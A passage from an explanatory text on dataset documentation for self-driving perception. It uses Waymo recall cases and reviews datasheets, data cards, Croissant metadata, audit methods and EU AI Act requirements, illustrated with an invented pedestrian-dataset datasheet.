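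Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, which the bus signals with flashing red lights and a stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school-bus cases to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. Some cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved out of the way. The cause lies in prediction and planning. Because the cars had responded to the buses at first, more labelled pictures of buses would not obviously have prevented this. The prediction software may itself have learned from data, but Waymo does not discuss that in the filing.

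NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then, the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to a letter that NHTSA published. Five happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November assured the district that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not yet have had the update, since installation took until 17 November.

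That explanation does not fit an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The immediate error was the worker's, which suggests a problem in operation. Better perception might have made the query unnecessary, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

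On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported that the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The causes of those later incidents are still unknown. A stopped school bus is easy to foresee and would be on any list of conditions for American streets. The case suggests that a system can handle a listed situation badly even when its cars have met it many times.

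In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. If the SUV hid the child until the last moment, a lower speed would have helped more than adding images of children to the dataset.

The freeway cases come closest to a failure of perception. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including a better response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributes this behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The remedy addressed both possible causes and also included lower speeds and more help from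 remote workers. A lack of suitable training images could explain the failures of recognition, but so could other faults, and the filing does not show which was responsible.

These filings are limited as evidence because the manufacturer writes them and can leave out the underlying cause. The form has a separate field for the cause, but it is blank in Waymo's filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, and marked "NR" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which concerns collisions with chains and gates. A dataset could plausibly lack thin chains, but an outsider cannot check this from the filing. The recall reports do not mention training data, but this is only weak evidence that it played no part.

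Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and the problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that California barred the company's cars from freeways in November and that Waymo issued two more recalls days later. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and others had failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. The cars that entered closed lanes may again have overlooked the closures or given them too little priority. Either way, Waymo had already reviewed the earlier failures and updated the software in June to correct the problem.

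## What datasheets and data cards record

Waymo's recall filings do not show whether its training data contained enough examples of closed freeway lanes. A written description of the dataset could show this, and since 2018 researchers have proposed standard formats for such descriptions. A datasheet answers a fixed set of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling, uses and upkeep. A data card is a structured summary for several kinds of reader, arranged in levels of increasing detail.

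### The datasheet

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues circulated the first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* in March 2018 and published the final version in 2021. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A January 2020 draft gives the example of capacitors, which share one idealised model but depart from it in practice, in ways that may be harmless in one circuit and harmful in another. Datasets have similar quirks. EuroCity Persons, for example, labels wheelchair users as riders, which matters a great deal to a team building automatic brakes but not to one counting cars.

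The analogy with electronics is imperfect because electronics manufacturers follow international standards for testing components, so buyers can compare their figures. Dataset makers describe errors however they choose. In the 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues also caution that a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains or to track its provenance and versions.

The published datasheet has 50 questions in seven groups, and each group ends with an invitation to add comments.

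| Group | Questions | One of them, adapted to pedestrian images |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Who paid for the recordings? |
| Composition | 15 | Are there any errors or duplicates? |
| Collection process | 11 | Which sensors did the team use, and how did it check them? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Did the team keep the original images? |
| Uses | 5 | For which tasks is the dataset unsuitable? |
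| Distribution | 6 | Do other companies' licences restrict the images? |
| Maintenance | 7 | How will users hear about corrected labels? |

Gebru and colleagues ask creators to read the questions on composition and collection before they gather any data, while they can still change the plan, and to answer them afterwards. For example, one question is whether the dataset identifies groups of people, such as age groups, and how many of each it contains. A team that reads this before its first drive can add age to the labelling instructions and send the car past schools at the end of the school day, instead of having to write "unknown" or pay for a second round of labelling and driving later. Gebru and colleagues also do not want software to fill in the answers, because the creators would then skip the thinking.

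The datasheet's developers revised its questions over about two years. They wrote trial datasheets for two well-known datasets and tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. After seeing how the teams responded, they reworded questions that invited a yes or no. They also moved questions about law and ethics out of a separate section and into the relevant stages of the work, where teams were more likely to answer them. On lawyers' advice, they replaced questions about compliance with questions of fact. This helps an auditor because a company must then produce, for example, the exact wording of its notice to passers-by instead of an opinion on whether it complied with privacy law.

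### The data card

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) proposed a form for describing datasets that people with different jobs could read. The three Google researchers developed it over 24 months with 12 teams at a large technology company. The teams produced 22 cards for images, text, audio and other data. The researchers also surveyed 191 people at the company and spent three days with 30 experts from 16 teams. The experts had plenty of examples of poor documentation but could not name an exemplary one. The researchers merged recurring questions into a template with 31 themes, including funding and the instructions given to labellers.

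Pushkarna and colleagues divide the people around a dataset into producers, who create the dataset or its card; agents, who use the dataset or decide how others may use it; and users, who use the finished product. Producers tended to assume that readers had deep technical knowledge of similar datasets, but few agents did. At a car maker, the agents would include the engineer who trains the detector and a safety reviewer who may never look at the images. The card is for agents who can get technical help when they need it. Pushkarna and colleagues think users need a different kind of explanation, inside the product.

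To serve readers with different expertise, the card breaks each topic into at least three questions, which the researchers call telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. For children in a pedestrian dataset, they might be:

- **Telescope:** Do the labels include age?
- **Periscope:** How many boxes mark children, and how did annotators judge age?
- **Microscope:** Why did the team draw the line at 12 years old, and how could wrong guesses affect a comparison of miss rates?

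Answers become more detailed from left to right across the card. Telescope questions are the easiest to answer and the least useful. Software can often answer periscope questions, since many of them concern counts and other statistics. Microscope questions are the hardest because someone has to write down what the team knows but never documented. Their answers also did the most to help readers assess risks.

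One of the 22 cards, for example, was for a dataset of 30,000 photographs in which a team had labelled 100,000 boxes around people with each person's apparent gender and age. The card reported that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and the company's reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. Their questions led to the explanation that 30% of the boxes held people so small that the box covered less than 1% of the image. The team then added a section on box sizes. A reviewer who saw the same pattern in a driving dataset would know that any comparison of children with adults mostly concerns people close to the car.

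Producers of data cards often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, and carried over answers that were false for their own data. When unsure, they wrote "N/A", so readers could not tell whether the question did not apply or the answer was unknown. Pushkarna and colleagues therefore gave reviewers a scoring guide. Reviewers rate the card from "poor" to "outstanding" on five criteria, including accountability and risk, and must cite evidence and suggest an improvement for each rating. Reviewers found it easier to give useful comments with the guide, though the researchers describe their evidence for data cards as qualitative and anecdotal.

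| | Datasheet | Data card |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To make creators reflect and help others choose a suitable dataset | To give people with different expertise a common basis for decisions |
| Author | The creators, without automation | Several people, each covering what they know best, with software for some statistics |
| Main reader | Creators and possible users of the dataset | People who use, review or approve the dataset |
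| Form | Written answers to 50 questions | Short blocks on 31 themes, at three levels of detail |

Pushkarna and colleagues intend data cards to complement longer documents such as datasheets. A safety team could reasonably keep a card for the people who approve a release and a datasheet for the auditor who checks it.

### Records that software can read

A company with hundreds of datasets cannot search them easily if their descriptions are all in prose. Croissant is a standard format for describing a dataset in a file that programs can read, and it leaves the images unchanged. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released the current version, 1.1, on 29 January 2026 (MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026)). The paper that introduced the format, *Croissant* (2024), divides a description into four layers: general facts about the dataset, its files, how the records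 fit together, and what the data means for machine learning.

The layer on meaning in a Croissant file can state which convention a dataset uses for bounding boxes, so that a program places them correctly without anyone having to guess. Programs store a box as four numbers, such as 100, 200, 40 and 100. In one convention, the first two numbers give the centre of the box and the last two its width and height. In another, the first two give the top left corner. If a team reads a centre as a corner, it moves this box 20 pixels to the right and 50 down, and the overlap between the correct and shifted boxes, measured as intersection over union, is only 0.14.

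Version 1.1 also has a standard way to record provenance. The file can name the older dataset from which a new one derives, the process that produced it and the people or software responsible. Such a record for DukeMTMC-ReID would have let a program trace the cropped pedestrian images back to the withdrawn footage. The file can also carry terms of use, such as a ban on commercial use, but a program that ignores the ban can still load the images. The specification leaves it to whoever reads the file to interpret terms from outside vocabularies, so MLCommons (2026) overstates Croissant's role when it calls the format an "active enforcer" of such rules in its announcement of the new version.

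Most of this information is optional. MLCommons requires a name, a description, a web address, a creator, a licence, a publication date, a list of files and a few technical declarations. It recommends a version number and, for versioned datasets, strongly recommends hashes of the files. A dataset description can therefore be valid without explaining how the labels were made.

Croissant has spread widely. MLCommons reported in February 2026 that 700,000 datasets had Croissant descriptions, while the Open Data Institute, a co-author of version 1.1, counts more than 800,000 on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither measures quality. A repository can generate a basic description from information it already has, so many of these datasets may have descriptions that their creators did nothing to produce.

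MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) is a separate extension on responsible AI that addresses the questions a datasheet covers. Version 1.0, released in March 2024, defines 20 properties, including the annotation procedure, the number of human labels per item, disagreement between annotators, known biases and known limitations. All but one, the dates of collection, take free text. A program can therefore find the entry for limitations in thousands of datasets at once, but it cannot easily assess the entry's quality.

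In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made some of these properties compulsory for datasets submitted to its track on evaluations and datasets. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers would see a flag on any submission without them. The organisers supplied an online editor and a program that checks whether the file is complete and correctly formatted. The requirement gives researchers a strong reason to fill in the fields, but it does not cover the private datasets of car makers, which are never submitted to a conference.

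Security agencies approach documentation through the software supply chain. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program, much like a list of ingredients. If somebody discovers a flaw in one component, a company can search its inventories for every product that contains it. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what such an inventory should include for an AI system. Ten of its elements describe datasets:

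- name, description, content and identifier
- hash, provenance and licence
- statistical properties and the sensitivity of the data
- dependencies, meaning the software used on the dataset and any older dataset behind it

Like a lineage record, such an inventory helps a car maker find the detectors that depend on a poisoned dataset, but it is much less useful for judging whether those detectors are any good. The provenance element covers the labelling steps, but no element includes the label error rate or coverage of the operational design domain. The list is voluntary, and the working group considers an inventory insufficient unless companies connect it to tools that track known vulnerabilities.

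### Security questions for the datasheet

The original datasheet has no questions about deliberate attacks. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding four, each in an existing group:

1. Under motivation: does the dataset's purpose make an attack more likely?
2. Under preprocessing: what has the team done to protect the data against attacks?
3. Under uses: is there a list of known successful attacks and malicious access?
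4. Under maintenance: will there be security updates?

The second question is the most useful for a perception team, because the answer can include a check that someone else can repeat. The answer to the third is easy to misread, because "no known attacks" is true even if a supplier's employee has planted altered images that nobody has noticed. A careful team would also record how thoroughly it searched for attacks.

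Appel acknowledges that detailed answers could also help attackers, especially when the datasheet is public. A company could publish that it screens its images but show the method only to its auditors. Nobody has yet tested whether the questions make systems safer. Appel suggests that researchers attack systems documented with and without the questions and compare how often the attacks succeed.

### A datasheet for the pedestrian dataset

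The following invented example describes the dataset for retraining SMIRK's detector on real streets. The operational design domain is town streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, on dry or wet roads but not in snow. The team has recorded 8,000 more images of pedestrians with its own car to keep the detector from using the camera as a shortcut for predicting whether a pedestrian is present. Half of that car's 18,000 images now contain a pedestrian. The last column shows which entries come from the published templates and which were added for safety.

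| Entry | Answer | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Source and permission | 10,000 images come from a public dataset, release 2.1, whose licence allows commercial use. The team's car recorded 18,000. It carried a notice with an address for erasure requests, and the team acted on all four it received. Nobody asked passers-by for consent. | Datasheet |
| Sensors and calibration | The team's car has one colour camera, 1.4 metres above the road. Weekly checks against a printed target found errors of at most 0.6 pixels. The height of the public dataset's camera is unknown. | Datasheet. The size of the error is an addition. |
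| Places and dates | The team's car drove in Malmö and Lund from March to September 2026. The public images show twelve other cities in 2017 and 2018. | Datasheet |
| Labelling rules | Annotators box the full estimated outline of everyone at least 25 pixels high. Wheelchair users, people on scooters and road workers count as pedestrians. Training ignores regions with smaller people. | Datasheet and data card |
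| Annotator agreement | Two people labelled 1,000 images separately. Of the people whom at least one of them boxed, both boxed 91% by day and 78% at night. | Data card, for the policy on disagreement. The figures are an addition. |
| Known label errors | 12 of 600 random boxes were wrong (95% interval 1.1% to 3.5%). In a search of 400 whole images, 46 of 1,000 people had no box, 31 of them at night. | Datasheet. The measured rates are an addition. |
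| Coverage by condition | Images with pedestrians from the team's car: 5,200 on dry days, 1,300 on wet days, 2,300 on dry nights and 200 on wet nights, all 200 from two evenings in Malmö. The public dataset has none on wet nights. | Addition. The datasheet has only a general question about representativeness. |
| Known gaps | Nobody is lying in the road. Only nine people wear reflective workwear at night. | Data card, for limitations. The comparison with the operational design domain is an addition. |
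| Rule for splitting the data | All images from Lund are for testing, one district of Malmö is for validation, and the rest are for training. | Datasheet |
| Unsuitable uses | Snow, faster roads, identifying individuals, and measuring the miss rate for wheelchair users, of whom the test set has 38. | Datasheet |
| Known attacks | The team knows of none. Nobody has searched the public images for tampering. | Appel |
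| Version history | 1.0 (June 2026): 20,000 images. 1.1 (October 2026): 8,000 more images with pedestrians, and 240 wheelchair users changed from "rider" to "pedestrian". Detector D1 used version 1.0 and needs retraining. | Datasheet and data card. The affected detector is an addition. |

Most of the additions replace a description with a measurement. Gebru and colleagues were concerned mainly with unwanted social biases and misuse, so they ask in more detail about the people in a dataset than about physical conditions. A safety engineer needs more detail on weather, light and sensors to compare the data with the operational design domain.

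Several entries affect how a careful reader would use the dataset. The test set has only 38 wheelchair users, so if the detector missed 20% of them, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. Because the camera height is unknown, someone should check whether the public images show people from the same angle as the camera on the team's car.

The most serious problem is that the test set contains no pedestrians on wet nights, although the car is supposed to drive then. A reviewer would notice this only by comparing two entries, which show that all the images of pedestrians on wet nights come from Malmö and all the test images come from Lund. The detector's overall score could therefore be excellent without showing how well it detects pedestrians in those conditions. The team should have listed wet nights among the unsuitable uses or, better, recorded pedestrians on wet nights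 in Lund.

### A vague answer and one that an auditor could check

Suppose that the team had described its coverage like this:

> The dataset includes pedestrians in a wide range of weather and lighting conditions.

The sentence is true, but it would be equally true with two images from wet nights or 20,000. No auditor could show it to be false, and it hides the gap in the test set. The team could have written this instead:

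> The test car recorded 200 images of pedestrians in Malmö on two wet nights, 11 and 24 September 2026. The attached list gives each file's name, time and position. "Night" means after sunset, and "wet" means water covers at least half of the visible road.

An auditor can now count the files, compare the times with sunset and the dates with weather records, and check the road surface in a sample of the images. If there was no rain in Malmö on 24 September, or if a third of the images show dry asphalt, the answer is wrong and the team has to explain it. The definitions matter as much as the number, because without them the team and the auditor could classify the same damp street differently.

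Both answers are free text, so either could go into a Croissant file, and a program that checks only completeness and format would accept both. The second answer also doesn't show whether 200 images from two evenings are enough. To judge that, the auditor would need to know what number the team had set as its requirement before it started driving, and why.

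## Whether documentation makes data choices auditable

An audit is a check by someone who did not make the decisions and does not have to take the developers' word for them. In the pedestrian example, an auditor could check the claim about wet nights because the team had written down where and when it recorded the images. Without that record, the auditor would have to infer the locations and times from the images or find engineers who may have left the company.

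The main argument for documentation as a means of accountability is that a written answer about the data has an author and a date, so an auditor knows whom to question, and that a precise answer can be checked and found false. *TechOps* (2025), a set of documentation templates for the European Union's AI Act, cites earlier research for the view that structured documentation supports audits and oversight by regulators. Writing the documentation may also help before an audit, because a team that has to state how many wheelchair users are in its test set has to count them.

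Critics object that companies fill in forms because they have to, and that nobody then compares the answers with the data. The Google researchers who developed data cards saw people copy answers from other cards even though those answers were false for their own datasets. Such a document can be worse than none if a manager takes it as a sign that somebody has checked the data.

### What engineers do with a datasheet

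*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested whether a datasheet changes what engineers notice. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a task with several built-in ethical problems, in which a chain of jewellers wanted software to detect faces in its shops and, later, to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs of faces, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared white. Boyd randomly chose 11 engineers to also receive a datasheet. Everyone thought aloud while working on the task for about 25 minutes. Boyd then interviewed them, asking directly about ethical issues only at the end.

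Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of those seven raised it while reading the datasheet. One of them highlighted the phrase "basic demographic representativeness" and began to worry about how well image software works on different skin tones. Another engineer was given the datasheet but did not read it, and mentioned no ethical issue even when Boyd asked.

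These numbers are small. If datasheets had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so participants in both groups may have been thinking about racial bias and policing.

The task was face recognition, not driving, but some of the findings would also matter to a perception team. Two engineers without a datasheet planned to remove photographs with more than one face when cleaning the data, while most of the others thought such photographs were necessary. If a team removed crowds from a pedestrian dataset, its detector would have little training in telling people apart at a busy crossing.

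Participants in the experiment did not have to check whether the datasheet was true. Boyd had changed some details, such as the website the photographs came from, to stop them from finding the original dataset. Her results modestly support the idea that engineers notice more when they read a datasheet, but they are not evidence that engineers would catch a false one.

Datasheets may be less useful to the people who write them. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, asked each to answer all the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and then interviewed them again. The participants thought documentation was useful, for example in helping colleagues get to know a dataset. But they focused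 on whether people had permission to use the data and gave less thought to whether anyone should use it or what might go wrong. They did not connect the questions with responsible AI, although it is a large part of the questions' purpose. When they could not answer a question, they typically did not ask anyone else.

Some participants were also unsure what counted as a dataset when new data arrived continuously. A data flywheel creates the same problem, because the training set changes with every cycle.

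The participants wanted software to write as much of the documentation as possible and keep it up to date. *Datasheets for Datasets* opposes automation because it wants people to think about their answers. Both wishes are reasonable, and a team can largely satisfy both. It can use software to count the images from wet nights, which software does better than people, and write its own explanation of why it stopped collecting them at 200, which only the team can give.

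Heger and colleagues stress that their study does not evaluate datasheets. They gave participants all the questions at once in a Word document, with no guidance on when to answer each one, which is not what the datasheet's creators intended. Interviews with 14 people at one company also can't establish how common these habits are.

### What public datasets leave out

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, measured how much information accompanies popular datasets. Their study first appeared in 2023, so its figures are dated. They checked the download pages of 25 datasets from each of four sites (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository) for the information on a checklist based largely on the datasheet. Very few of the 100 pages had more than half of that information.

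| Information | Datasets that provided it |
|---|---|
| Tasks that people have already used the data for | 95% |
| Description of the contents | 92% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Uses they advise against | 2% |
| List of corrected errors | 0% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% |

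The documentation was best at describing what people can do with the data. It was worst at describing how the data was produced and what is wrong with it, which is mainly what an auditor needs to know. The complete absence of corrections is unlikely to be a sign of quality, given how many errors researchers find when they relabel well-known datasets.

The design of the website made a large difference. All the OpenML and UC Irvine datasets stated a licence, but only 48% of those on Hugging Face did. All the Hugging Face datasets had information about updates, but none of those on OpenML or UC Irvine did. Much of what looks like carelessness by creators may therefore depend on which fields a site displays. This favours compulsory fields like those NeurIPS introduced in 2026.

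Rondina and colleagues counted an item as missing even if it appeared in an accompanying paper, and they did not check whether the information they found was correct. They collected their sample before Hugging Face added computer vision datasets, and the number of datasets on the site had grown nearly tenfold by the time they published.

The later check of well-known driving datasets by Abbaspour and colleagues also found gaps, mainly in the evidence on label accuracy and coverage.

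Good datasheets exist. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) examines ten that were chosen for their high quality, none of them about driving. On average, 88% of the sentences in each contained information an engineer could use to specify a system, such as an intended use or a known limitation. The main faults were repetition and an uneven level of detail.

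None of these studies measures whether documentation leads to fewer perception failures. Boyd's experiment comes closest, but it ended with a plan and nobody had to train a model. Researchers could go further by giving several teams the same pedestrian dataset, in which wheelchair users are labeled "rider", and giving only half of the teams a datasheet that mentions this. They could then compare how many wheelchair users each team's detector missed.

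### From a completed form to an audit

To judge a dataset, an auditor has to trace each safety requirement to the data the team collected for it, the test that checked the result and the decision to accept that result. ISO/PAS 8800 requires part of this traceability. A datasheet describes the data but does not link it to the requirements, tests or decisions.

Suppose the team in the pedestrian example kept the following records for wet nights.

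| Link | Record | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | February 2026: the detector must find 95% of pedestrians within 30 metres on wet nights. | The team set the target before it began recording, so it did not fit the target to the results. |
| Data | 200 images of pedestrians from two wet evenings in Malmö | The files exist and the roads are wet, but two evenings offer little variety. |
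| Test | The detector found 96% of the pedestrians in the images from Lund. | None of those images shows a pedestrian on a wet night, so the test has no bearing on this requirement. |
| Decision | The project leader approved the detector for every condition in the operational design domain. | Nobody wrote down a reason for including wet nights. |

All four records are accurate, but together they do not support the decision.

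One way to try to build an audit trail afterwards is to turn the sentences of a finished datasheet into requirements. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff tried this with three standard templates. The strictest allows only the verb "shall", so a cautious statement that a dataset is "believed to be more representative" becomes a firm one. Two of the templates also had no natural place for known limitations. The third, Volere, suits an audit best because it could hold all the relevant information, with limitations and open issues recorded alongside the requirements.

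However, the method is a weak basis for an audit, because a dataset will always meet requirements derived from its own description. In one example, a description of how radiologists had labelled a set of chest X-rays became a requirement that the dataset "shall have" such labels. The exercise can help a new team discover what the dataset's creators assumed, but an auditor needs requirements written before the data was collected.

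The auditor also has to choose which images to inspect, because the company could pick its best ones. The company can first give the auditor a list of all its image and label files, with a cryptographic hash for each. The auditor then requests a random sample of the files and checks them against the hashes to confirm that the company has not replaced or corrected any since handing over the list. A dishonest company could still leave bad files off the list, so the auditor should compare the list with the logs of the training run.

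An independent check of the labels can test the figures in the datasheet. The team reported 12 errors in 600 boxes, or 2%. If the auditor has other people examine 600 newly drawn boxes, the following formula helps to judge whether chance could explain a different result:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates that the team and the auditor found, n₁ and n₂ are their sample sizes, and p is the error rate in both samples combined. Chance seldom produces a z above about 2. If the auditor finds 30 errors, z is 2.8 and the team should explain the difference. If the auditor finds 18, z is 1.1, so both results could easily come from the same true error rate. An audit of this size would probably expose a team that reported 40% of its errors, but not one that reported two thirds. Both groups of reviewers must also follow the same labelling rules, or the auditor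 may mistake a different convention for dishonesty.

Finally, an audit goes out of date when the data changes. The team in the example corrected the labels of 240 wheelchair users in version 1.1 of its dataset, but trained detector D1 on version 1.0. An auditor who read the newer datasheet while cars were still running D1 would wrongly conclude that those people had counted as pedestrians in training. The records therefore have to link the software in the cars to the exact version of the data it was trained on.

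A company that retrains its detector every few weeks cannot repeat the whole audit each time, but it could agree with the auditor in advance on which changes require a new one. Adding another thousand dry-road images might need only the usual regression tests, whereas a new supplier or a change in the labelling rules would justify checking the labels again.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act legally requires some of these practices for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III, and AI that serves as a safety component in the kinds of regulated product covered by Annex I.

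Under the current rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, a developer's data management must cover, among other things, the origin of the data, how people labelled and cleaned it, the assumptions about what it measures, and any gaps that prevent compliance. These requirements partly correspond to the two hazards on the Siemens list, an untrustworthy source and a lack of data understanding. The data must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system.

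The data for training, validation and testing must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and developers must make it as complete and error-free as they can. The Commission's short summary of the article omits this last qualification and calls for error-free datasets. The summary has no legal force, and no developer could satisfy it. Even after Penquitt and colleagues carefully relabelled KITTI, some visible objects still had no label.

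According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, a company must prepare documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date and make it clear enough for authorities to judge whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents as the Act originally set them out. They include "datasheets" that describe where the training data came from and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned it. The company also has to describe its test data, state how accurate the system is for particular groups of people, and supply test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A signature establishes who has to answer for a result, but that person may work for the company.

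Annex IV does not require a company to answer the 50 questions in the published datasheet, measure the rate of label errors or trace each requirement to a test. A company might therefore claim only that its images show "a wide range of weather". An authority could reject that answer under Article 11 because nobody can assess compliance from it.

Technical standards should eventually settle when data counts as "sufficiently representative". A system that follows one of the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management. Developers still have no harmonised standard that explains how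 representative their data must be.

This delay is one reason why the duties do not apply yet. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved the date for the sensitive uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

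If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as such a change, which matters a great deal for software that a company retrains every few weeks.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the reforms "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has postponed the problem instead of fixing it. The rules on data partly support her view, since the amendments kept the main quality criteria of Article 10. Companies have longer to prepare, but nobody has yet defined the standard of quality they must meet.

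### Who may look inside the data

A company has good reasons to keep its training data private. The data may have cost more to collect than the software cost to develop, and a list of its gaps would show competitors and attackers where the detector is weak. But if auditors can't see the data either, nobody outside the company can test the claims in the datasheet.

The European Commission's *Article 74* page covers market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products on the EU market. In the original wording of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers of high-risk systems must give these authorities "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as their work requires it. Access can be remote, so the images can stay on the company's servers. The Act protects source code more strongly than data, because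 an authority must submit a reasoned request and show, among other things, that it needs the code to assess compliance.

These powers belong to public authorities and don't give customers, journalists or people injured by a car access to the datasets. A company could let an independent auditor inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish the auditor's questions, sample sizes and results without images. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, but they could see what the auditor had checked.

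Privacy is harder to reconcile with an audit, because street images show people who never agreed to appear in them. Blurring their faces protects them but can remove details a reviewer needs, for example to judge whether a person is a child.

Labels for ethnicity or health are even more sensitive. Regulation 2026/1744 lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. They must keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends. These safeguards make sense, but an outside auditor who arrives a year later may be able to read the detector's score for each group without being able to recalculate it. Bringing in the auditor while the developer still has the labels would help, if the safeguards allow it.

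### Cars follow a different route

Car makers do not have to comply with Articles 10 and 11 directly. In the EU, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and the Act leaves products under this system mostly to their own legislation. Under Regulation 2026/1744, high-risk AI in such products is subject only to the Act's classification rule, a new article on testing in real conditions and the Act's closing provisions.

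Two of those closing provisions concern cars. According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, when the Commission writes certain detailed rules under the EU's vehicle safety regulation, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces the same instruction for the regulation on type approval. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include those on data and documentation. But the instruction binds the Commission, not the manufacturer, and the Commission can take a requirement into account without adopting it.

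The 2026 amendments moved machinery onto the same route as cars, and the Commission must write matching safety requirements for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028. There is no firm date for the rest of the group, including cars. The regulation's introduction states only that sector laws will include corresponding requirements "in due course". Software that detects pneumonia in X-rays may therefore need a datasheet under the Act years before software that detects pedestrians from a car.

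The United States relies more on crash reports and recall notices, which companies file after a failure. Waymo's recall notices, for example, do not describe its training data, so they do little to help auditors assess it.
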